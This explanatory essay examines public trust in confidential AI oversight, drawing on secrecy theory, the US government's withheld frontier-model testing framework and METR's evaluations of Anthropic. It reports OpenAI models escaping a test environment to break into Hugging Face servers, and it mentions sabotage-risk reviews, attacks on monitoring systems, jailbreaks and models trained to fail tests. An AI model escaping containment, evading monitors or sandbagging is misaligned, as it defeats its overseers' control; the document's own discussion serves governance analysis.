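# Legitimacy and public trust in AI oversight conducted out of public view

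## Why an overseer working in secret is hard to trust

Confidential oversight is the review of an organisation by people who see non-public information and may publish only part of what they find. Bank supervisors, the judges who approve foreign-intelligence surveillance in the United States, and legislators on intelligence committees all work this way. In the 2020s the practice spread to artificial intelligence. A government office or an outside evaluator tests a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) and reads some of the developer's internal documents. It then announces that the model is acceptable, but the public sees little or none of the evidence.

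A reviewer who announces that they found no serious problems in a model may have tested it hard. They may also have gone easy on it, or found something serious and kept quiet because the developer pays for the next review. The announcement would read the same in each case, and nobody outside can rerun the tests.

Developers and governments have decent reasons for withholding what a reviewer saw. A report that explains exactly how a tester got a model to help with a pathogen or a break-in would also show others how to do it. Details of how a company guards its model would help thieves and foreign intelligence services, and the way it trained the model is a trade secret worth a great deal to its rivals. Most of these reasons also apply outside AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists trade secrets and state interests such as defence among the usual grounds for refusing access to official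 documents. It adds that a refusal need not be total, since documents can be disclosed later or only to selected people.

People with something to hide can cite the same grounds for secrecy as people who need it. Ashley Deeks (2020) describes four abuses of secrecy in *Secrecy Surrogates*, a law article about the American executive branch. Officials can use secrecy to conceal unlawful acts, bad or controversial judgments, and incompetence. They can also use it to avoid defending a decision in public, even when they have done nothing embarrassing. Deeks adds that these abuses make it harder for the public to believe the executive when secrecy really is necessary.

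A cleared reviewer is a person outside the reviewed body who is authorised to see its secret information. The review may be followed by a public summary, which gives the conclusions and some reasons but not all the evidence. A careful reviewer attaches a redaction statement describing what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

### Legitimacy, trust and trustworthiness

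Legitimacy is the right to decide. Whether a body has it depends on stated standards, such as lawful appointment or fair procedure, and not on public opinion. Perceived legitimacy, which polls can measure, is how far people accept a body's decisions and believe it has the right to make them. An inspector can have either one without the other, since people may trust a fraudulent inspector or disbelieve a scrupulous one.

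The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about European integration, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Vivien Schmidt criticized scholars for trading these off against each other while ignoring the process of governing that lies between them. She called the legitimacy of that process throughput legitimacy. Her *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) matches input, throughput and output legitimacy to political, procedural and performance legitimacy, respectively. Her *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) gives five criteria for throughput legitimacy: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

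Secrecy damages input, throughput and output legitimacy to different degrees. A state body that tests AI models can keep its input legitimacy almost intact, because a legislature can create the body, fund it and define its powers in public. Throughput legitimacy suffers more. The public mostly can't watch how the body makes decisions (transparency of process), though the body can still explain them publicly afterwards, with gaps (transparency of rationale). Output legitimacy is hard to demonstrate, because the best result a confidential overseer can point to is a disaster that never happened, and an outsider can't tell whether the overseer prevented it or the model was harmless all along.

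The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to the complaint that public life needs more trust. Trust is an attitude towards somebody, while trustworthiness is being competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anyone trusts you. O'Neill thinks more trust is a silly aim, since it includes trust in crooks, and that the sensible aim is for people to trust only the trustworthy. To do that, they need evidence they can use, which usually comes from publicity. In a line quoted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), O'Neill describes the common expectation that publicity will "deter corruption and poor performance". Confidential oversight removes much of the evidence publicity would provide, so people rely on whatever they can see, mainly who the reviewer is and who pays.

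People who cannot see an AI overseer's test results have little to judge it by except its ties to the companies it checks, and those ties are not reassuring. In September 2026, Bradley Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that four leading American companies had endorsed a possible pause in AI development, and that critics immediately expressed distrust of the companies. Potential evaluators were distrusted too. Many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of models for their analyses. Sceptics told Olson that such ties made METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic had suggested, unacceptable to competitors. These ties do not prove dishonesty, but it would be odd to ask the public to ignore them.

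### When a democracy may keep secrets

In a 1999 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that citizens are supposed to judge what officials do, yet some policies work only if citizens don't know about them. Officials also can't ask permission for a particular secret, because asking would reveal it. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) recounts that Thompson called this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle" of secrecy.

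Thompson's solution, quoted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Officials may keep the contents secret if the decision to have such secrets and the rules for keeping them are public. American classification already works partly this way. The documents are secret, but the executive order on how to classify and declassify them is published. Pozen describes the idea as a sequence in which the people first decide openly how much transparency to give up, officials then act in secret within those limits, and the public later learns enough to judge what they did.

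For AI testing, the equivalent would be a public law stating which models need a review, which kinds of result stay confidential and for how long, and who decides. The American government has not published its framework for testing AI models, so by this standard it is keeping secret the part that most needs to be public.

In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska gives Thompson's position a firmer basis. People disagree about what information citizens need, so someone has to turn a vague right to know into rules, and in a democracy the legislature does this. A freedom-of-information act grants access to some documents and exempts others, so the exemptions have the same democratic origin as the right. This is a good argument against treating all official secrecy as theft from the public. But it lets the state set the limits of its own exposure, and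 it doesn't help when officials keep secrets without going through the legislature.

Officials who avoid accountability usually say that secrecy was necessary. Mokrosinska challenges that claim in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), published on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). She addresses its most respectable version, which holds that officials must normally be accountable, but that survival comes first once a threat passes some threshold. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project on these grounds. Mokrosinska objects that the threshold won't stay fixed. When a threat arises that nobody foresaw when setting the threshold, officials reason that they must lower it, and nothing in the argument stops them from doing so again.

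The British government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to block the release of Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner pointed out that requests for the most important minutes would, by definition, always look exceptional.

Mokrosinska does not conclude that emergency secrecy is always wrong. She borrows David Owen's distinction between justification, which rests on reasons available before the act, and vindication, where people look back on a wrong act and find that, all things considered, they have no reason to regret it. Secrecy that rests on necessity alone can at best be vindicated. Her argument is strong against improvised secrecy but seems weaker against routine reviews under a standing statute, which hardly depart from the rules. In practice, it also means that nobody can vindicate a decision whose records stay closed permanently.

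### Known secrets and unknown ones

People can also approve of a public rule allowing secrecy without foreseeing what will be kept secret under it, a limit that Thompson's formula tends to obscure. During the Second World War, everyone in the United States knew that the military had secrets, and the public broadly approved. Hardly anyone imagined that these included radiation experiments on human subjects.

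Pozen uses this example to refine the distinction between deep and shallow secrets, which he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is deep when the public doesn't know it exists, and shallow when people know somebody is withholding something and can make some estimate of what it is. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if an agency admits to holding them but refuses to release them, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency has any idea they exist. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it.

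It matters a great deal what kinds of people know a secret. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only intelligence officers and a few White House officials know, the secret is safe because they have similar training and loyalties. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers also know, they may well get the plot called off, since their job is to enforce the law, even though the public still knows nothing. In this sense, a review by five people from different institutions is less secret than a review by fifty colleagues.

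The depth of a secret also determines which remedies can work. A freedom-of-information request has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows there is something to sue about, so neither works against a deep secret. Pozen therefore favours rules that make officials disclose, without being asked, the types of activity they undertake, with the reasons and the legal authority, while the specific targets and sources stay secret. A redaction statement such as "Results on biological weapons removed" works the same way on a small scale, keeping the secret shallow, whereas omitting a whole category of tests without saying so creates a deep one.

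Still, a shallow secret tells outsiders only where the gap is. They must still take the reviewer's word for what lies inside it.

### Trusting the people who are let in

Rahul Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) makes the main case against trusting overseers who work in secret. Only someone with access to the secret material can identify an abuse of secrecy, and Sagar considers the candidates for that role one by one.

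Judges defer to agencies' claims about secrecy. A review in the Claremont Review of Books describes one of the book's examples, a 1980 lawsuit in which the activist Morton Halperin asked the CIA for the names and fees of private lawyers it had hired. The agency replied that a trained analyst could work out the size of a covert operation from its legal bill. The reviewer finds this implausible, but the judge accepted it on the ground that a court without expertise must give the agency's statements substantial weight.

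Legislators depend on the executive for their information, and the executive can choose what to show them. They also can't tell voters what they have learned. Eric Posner notes in *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This* that a few members of Congress knew about the torture of the Bush years and the National Security Agency's surveillance, and did nothing. Jason Manosevitz, reviewing Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* for a CIA journal, reports Sagar's more favourable point that Congress investigates well once a leak or a whistleblower has made a case public.

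Even if all this were fixed and a small group of legislators had full access to everything, Sagar thinks suspicion would shift to them, because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view". This is his main argument, and it does not depend on any overseer being lazy or corrupt, because the public could not tell a good committee from a bad one.

Sagar reluctantly ends up relying on whistleblowers and wants the public to examine their motives. Katrina Forrester (2013), in *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?*, accepts his case against institutions but rejects the test of motives, arguing that what matters is what a whistleblower uncovers. Her position on motives is stronger, at least where outsiders can check the documents.

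The regress shows that a secret overseer cannot remove the need for trust, but it doesn't show that every arrangement needs the same amount. Sagar himself suggests that a president can gain credibility by sharing secrets with political opponents, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he put the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox in charge of the army and the navy. Two insiders who are eager to expose each other's wrongdoing are harder to corrupt than one, and the public can know who they are even if what they read stays secret.

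Deeks agrees that Congress, the courts and leakers are poor stand-ins for the public, and looks instead to others who already have some inside access: technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. They have expertise the executive lacks and can object without leaking anything, but they act as a check only while the executive needs their cooperation. Allies, for instance, pushed back when the Trump administration urged them to keep equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei out of their networks.

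In an essay for Just Security, Deeks extends the argument to the use of AI by defence and intelligence agencies, which she calls a "double black box". Classification hides the decision from the public, and the model's workings are obscure even to the officials who rely on it. She wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk systems, modelled on the covert action statute, or at least to require reports. She again counts on companies and allies to add pressure.

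Her stand-ins fit classified military AI better than the testing of commercial models, where the company is under review and can hardly also stand in for the public. The inner black box, however, applies to commercial models too. Nobody fully understands the system, so even an honest reviewer with full access may miss a fault. An outsider therefore has to worry about both whether the reviewer is honest and whether an honest reviewer would have noticed a fault.

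### What an all-clear is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how these two worries combine. Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault. An honest reviewer flags 80% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. A captured reviewer, who serves the developer's interests, clears every model.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are faulty. The honest reviewer clears 20 of the faulty models and 855 of the 900 sound ones, so 2.3% of the 875 cleared models are faulty. The captured reviewer clears all 1,000, so a cleared model has the same 10% chance of being faulty as it had before the review.

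An outsider who doesn't know whether the reviewer is honest has to average the results for the two kinds of reviewer, weighting each by how likely it seems. If the reviewer is 70% likely to be honest, the expected number of cleared models is 0.7 × 875 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 912.5, and the expected number of faulty ones among them is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. For the outsider, the chance that a cleared model is faulty is therefore 44 / 912.5, or about 4.8%.

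| Belief that the reviewer is honest | Chance of a serious fault after one all-clear | Belief in honesty after ten all-clears in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 38% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

So doubt about a reviewer's honesty can remove most of what the public would learn from a competent review. At 30%, the public learns very little even if the reviewer did everything right.

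The last column comes from the reviewer's record. An honest reviewer clears a given model with probability 0.875, so the chance of clearing ten in a row is 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. A captured reviewer always clears all ten. By Bayes' rule, ten all-clears lower a 70% belief that the reviewer is honest to 0.7 × 0.26 ÷ (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3), or 38%. An eleventh all-clear, worded the same as the first, then leaves a 7.3% chance of a fault, compared with 4.8% after the first.

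One published adverse finding restores the lost trust. A captured reviewer never issues one, so belief that the reviewer is honest rises to 100%, higher than it started. The finding doesn't have to be correct. The honest reviewer flags 125 of 1,000 models, 45 of which are sound, and those false alarms establish honesty just as well as the correct findings do.

Real cases will break the assumptions, some of them badly:

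- The calculation treats honesty as fixed. Reviewers change employers, lose staff and come to depend on a client, so an adverse finding from three years ago says little about this year's all-clear.
- It treats the models as independent. Successive versions of one system may all share a fault or all lack it. In the extreme case, ten all-clears lower the 70% belief only to 56%, because a long clean run may just mean a careful developer.
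- It rules out staged findings. If a captured reviewer flags one model in twenty at random, for show, ten all-clears take the belief to 51%, and an adverse finding after that lifts it to 72%, well short of certainty.
- It assumes that adverse findings reach the public at all. Suppose the reviewer reports faults privately, the developer repairs them, and only the final approval appears. Then an honest reviewer and a captured one produce the same unbroken row of all-clears, and the record tells outsiders nothing about which they have.

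That last failure may be the most common, since a quiet repair suits both the reviewer and the developer. The reviewer can correct it by publishing the finding once the repair is done.

Three broader remedies are in use or under discussion. A public summary gives outsiders some reasons they can check against what they already know. A cleared advocate is a lawyer or expert who enters secret proceedings to argue against the party asking for approval. Declassification releases the records once the danger has passed, so that people can compare the reviewer's past assurances with the evidence the reviewer saw.

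## The US government's unpublished framework for testing AI models

The United States government reviews some of the most capable AI models before their release. It doesn't publish its findings, and since August 2026 it has also refused to publish the rules it follows. President Trump started the process with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

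Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

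By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before other outside partners get it. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" for early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not make this framework classified, and under one clause it cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the 30 days replaced an earlier idea of 90, and participation might be close to compulsory because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and national security scrutiny.

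### Two restrictions before the rules existed

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid the difficulties of blocking only foreign nationals. The government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

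Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that later sued for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Officials had never before used this legal authority to control access to an AI model. They first restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, then lifted all the controls on June 30. The whole shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

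In late June, at the government's request and without any public order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the general release followed on July 9. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had approved access to frontier models by early August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

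The government imposed neither restriction under the framework, which the agencies were still writing. But any company deciding whether to volunteer for a review now knew that the government could impose a similar restriction on it within an afternoon.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, used to publish its assessments. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly directed it to stop. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised those reports, and by November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), treated the halt as fact. The United States therefore stopped publishing something close to a public summary just as the reviews began to determine who could use a model.

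### A rulebook that companies could not photograph

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

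The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The companies are "essentially relying on memory" for the rules of a programme they are supposed to join, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework applies to closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer must restrict its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses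 it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model.

A month later, companies still didn't know whom to contact, who would examine their models, or which models the framework covered. One source told Axios that the definition of covered models amounts to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

The framework also has no process for reporting incidents publicly. That omission stood out after July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, though under heavy criticism, was more open about the attack than the government that reviews it. Protect Democracy points out that within about six weeks the public had detailed accounts from OpenAI and from the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research.

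If the sources remember correctly, the unpublished framework does not define its central term, "national security risk". Officials would find that hard to defend, and Deeks's list of abuses includes using secrecy to avoid defending a decision in public. This is a possible motive for withholding the framework, but nobody has shown that it was the actual one.

### What the records request produced

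Groups on both sides of American politics pressed the government to publish the framework. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the president on September 9, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, noted that the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details published. They also objected that rules known only to the largest companies help entrench those companies.

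Secrecy may even reduce the number of firms that take part in the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry in the industry that firms that were never briefed may not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies, asking for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and its legal authority. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had called for in the same order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for an injunction. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group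 argued that a later victory would be worth little because new models were already going through the review, and stressed that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and a joint report to the court narrowed the request. On October 30 the cyber director's office, writing for all four agencies, still refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the index that came with the refusal.

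| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. Its use here needs explaining, because in August a government official described the framework as unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, or the seven pages may include a classified passage, such as the threshold. If only a passage is classified, one would expect the office to black it out and release the rest, but the office said it could not reasonably separate any part.

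Exemption 3 applies where another statute requires secrecy, and the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats by protecting what they share. It seems to fit information from companies better than rules the government wrote.

Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government argues that it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence. This is probably its strongest claim, since a company's customer list is worth money to competitors, but the claim doesn't cover the criteria for choosing among those customers.

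Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including lawyers' advice, communications with the president and deliberation before a decision. The draft order fits the exemption because it contains discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The finished framework fits badly, because American courts have generally not let agencies use the deliberation privilege for rules they apply, and officials had already shown the document to a group of companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal, in *SCOOP* (2026), that the agencies implementing the framework "do not have executive privilege". The government might answer that the framework is still changing, but it would then have to explain why it called the framework complete on August 3.

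Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. The public's knowledge of the framework's contents still comes from what people at the briefings told reporters.

The index gives outsiders the framework's title, date and length, so the framework is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense. It also shows that the only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft of the order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the seven-page framework is enough to bind anybody.

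### Who the testers answer to

When the rules are secret, people have to judge the review by who runs it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House. The centre had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

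On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was already weak. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

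Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a tiny office needs the president's attention, which might bring it more money. Both could be true, because a tester with White House backing may get a developer's cooperation more easily but have more trouble publishing something the White House dislikes.

The informality of the arrangement seems worse than the move itself. If a statute put the centre under the White House, outsiders would at least know whom to blame for a bad review. With an informal line of reporting, the Commerce Department is formally responsible, but someone else may be giving the instructions. Cairncross's position is also awkward, because his office is withholding the rules and, according to these reports, he helps manage the testers.

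### The case for secrecy

The administration has said little about its reasons for not publishing the framework. The Daily Signal mentions national security and says the document is still evolving, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked. A defender of the policy could offer stronger reasons than these.

Keeping the test contents secret is easy to justify. Anyone planning a cyberattack would like to know which attacks the government thinks a model can carry out, and therefore which defences it considers weak. Publication would also spoil the tests, because a developer that wanted its model to fall below the threshold could train it to fail those questions without removing the underlying skill.

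Published thresholds also have a drawback, because companies design products to fit just under them. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia made slower versions that stayed within the limits, and the government had to rewrite the rules a year later. De Mooy, who wants public thresholds, admits that the usual measure for AI, the amount of computing used in training, has the same weakness. A developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of computing, and a little additional training can change what a model can do without crossing the threshold.

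The names of trusted partners are sensitive because thieves could use them to find organisations holding an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. This reason differs from the one the government gave.

The argument about evasion is weaker in this case than it looks. The order allows officials to share the classified assessments with developers, the only people who could build a model to fall below the threshold. Secrecy therefore works best against people who couldn't use the assessments to evade review. Developers also don't need to evade a voluntary review, because they can decline it. Evasion is a problem only if companies feel unable to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the government's description of the framework as voluntary.

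Critics mostly accept secret tests but object to secret rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The libertarian Cato Institute takes nearly the same position. It would have the government withhold details that help attackers but publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. Cato argues that an outside evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which people can't use if it is kept from them.

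### What the government could publish

Export control offers a precedent for this division. De Mooy writes that for decades the rules have set public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A company could look up whether it needed permission without learning how the government would test its product. However, key length is easier to use as a public threshold than hacking ability, because a manufacturer knows the key length before anyone tests the product, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until training is over.

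De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, proposes judging any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. The questions are also convenient for sorting what could be public.

Her first question is which models the framework covers. She would publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the procedure the NSA director follows. Officials could add a rough public screen based on training computation. Earlier American rules and proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union set it at 10²⁵. Companies would game the screen, as Nvidia did, but a classified capability test behind it could catch some of them. Naming a category such as "finds and exploits unknown software flaws without human help" would barely help an attacker. The exact pass mark and the test questions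 should stay secret.

Publishing the time limits would carry hardly any risk. The 30-day maximum is already public, but not when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens if the deadline passes. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model once time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its grounds. A firm default might lead understaffed officials to let a dangerous model through. That is an objection to the default, but it isn't a reason to keep the rule secret.

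On early access, her third question, the government should treat its selection criteria differently from the names of those it admits. It could announce that it admits operators of power grids and hospitals, and how many of each, without publishing the list. Applicants would then know whether they stood a chance. At present, a rejected firm can't tell whether it was turned down for security reasons or to favour a competitor.

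Her fourth question is what a developer can do about a decision it believes is wrong. In June, Anthropic had ninety minutes, hardly enough time to read the directive and find a lawyer. She asks for written reasons (with narrow redactions for national security), a defined way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. The procedure could be fully public even if officials heard particular appeals in private.

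De Mooy calls for at least a yearly count of models reviewed, with the length and outcome of each review, an unclassified summary for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction. Outcomes are the most sensitive of these, because foreign spies who learned that officials had blocked an unreleased model would know which laboratory to break into. Delaying that disclosure until the model's release, or for a fixed number of months, seems sensible. Once customers are using a model, announcing a restriction reveals little, since they would notice the model's disappearance anyway.

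Outcomes are also the most useful information for a doubtful public. In the worked example of the captured reviewer, a single adverse finding proved the reviewer's honesty, but the shutdown of Fable 5 doesn't prove the same. Anthropic had already been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An unexplained penalty against it could therefore come from an honest reviewer who found a flaw or an official retaliating against the company. A table of outcomes for every company, with a sentence of reasons for each, would let outsiders check whether the government's opponents fare worse than its friends. With few cases a year, the comparison would be rough, but it would be better than guessing from one episode.

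The legal basis should be the easiest thing to publish, because naming the statute endangers nobody, even if Exemption 5 can protect a lawyer's memo on whether it applies. RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under published articles of the AI Act. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, but the public can read the phrase and complain that it is vague. Americans have to rely on anonymous sources to learn that their own government's definition is also vague.

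## METR at Anthropic: an outside evaluator with redacted evidence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has no legal power over any company, but it publishes far more about its reviews than the federal testers do, including the terms of its access and some account of what the company made it leave out.

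Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from frontier AI companies and can't accept donations from their employees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments, according to its *Updates*.

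The companies do give METR access to their models and a lot of free usage. A dispute with Anthropic wouldn't bankrupt METR, but METR could lose the inside access to the company that it needs for this kind of work.

### How the terms changed

METR did its early evaluations under non-disclosure agreements. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been taken out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions.

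Anthropic shared more that autumn. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it provided both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging human work was very low but not negligible. METR could therefore see exactly what would be withheld from the public. However, METR conceded that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

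A similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 followed in March 2026. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted version, summarised the redactions for readers, and judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was less satisfied in May, when it found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and question granularity. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. Six months later, METR found such a speed-up at Anthropic, without full automation.

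The same review shows that a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public never saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A company that omits sensitive evidence from its first draft has nothing to redact later, so its report may look more open than one with many visible redactions.

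Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

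However, the terms allowed each company a silent exit, meaning it could withdraw without METR telling the public, and METR admitted that it had softened some of its judgments. A redaction statement reveals neither, because softened wording leaves no visible gap and a company that has withdrawn doesn't appear in the report at all. The silent exit seems worse because companies with bad results have the most reason to use it, and readers can't correct for that if they don't know whether anyone left. In Pozen's terms, such a withdrawal would be a deep secret.

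### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company for weeks with nearly the same access as an employee. METR had already tried this on a small scale in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The next exercise was much larger. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and saw forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received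 a chance to try the unreleased models.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

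The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

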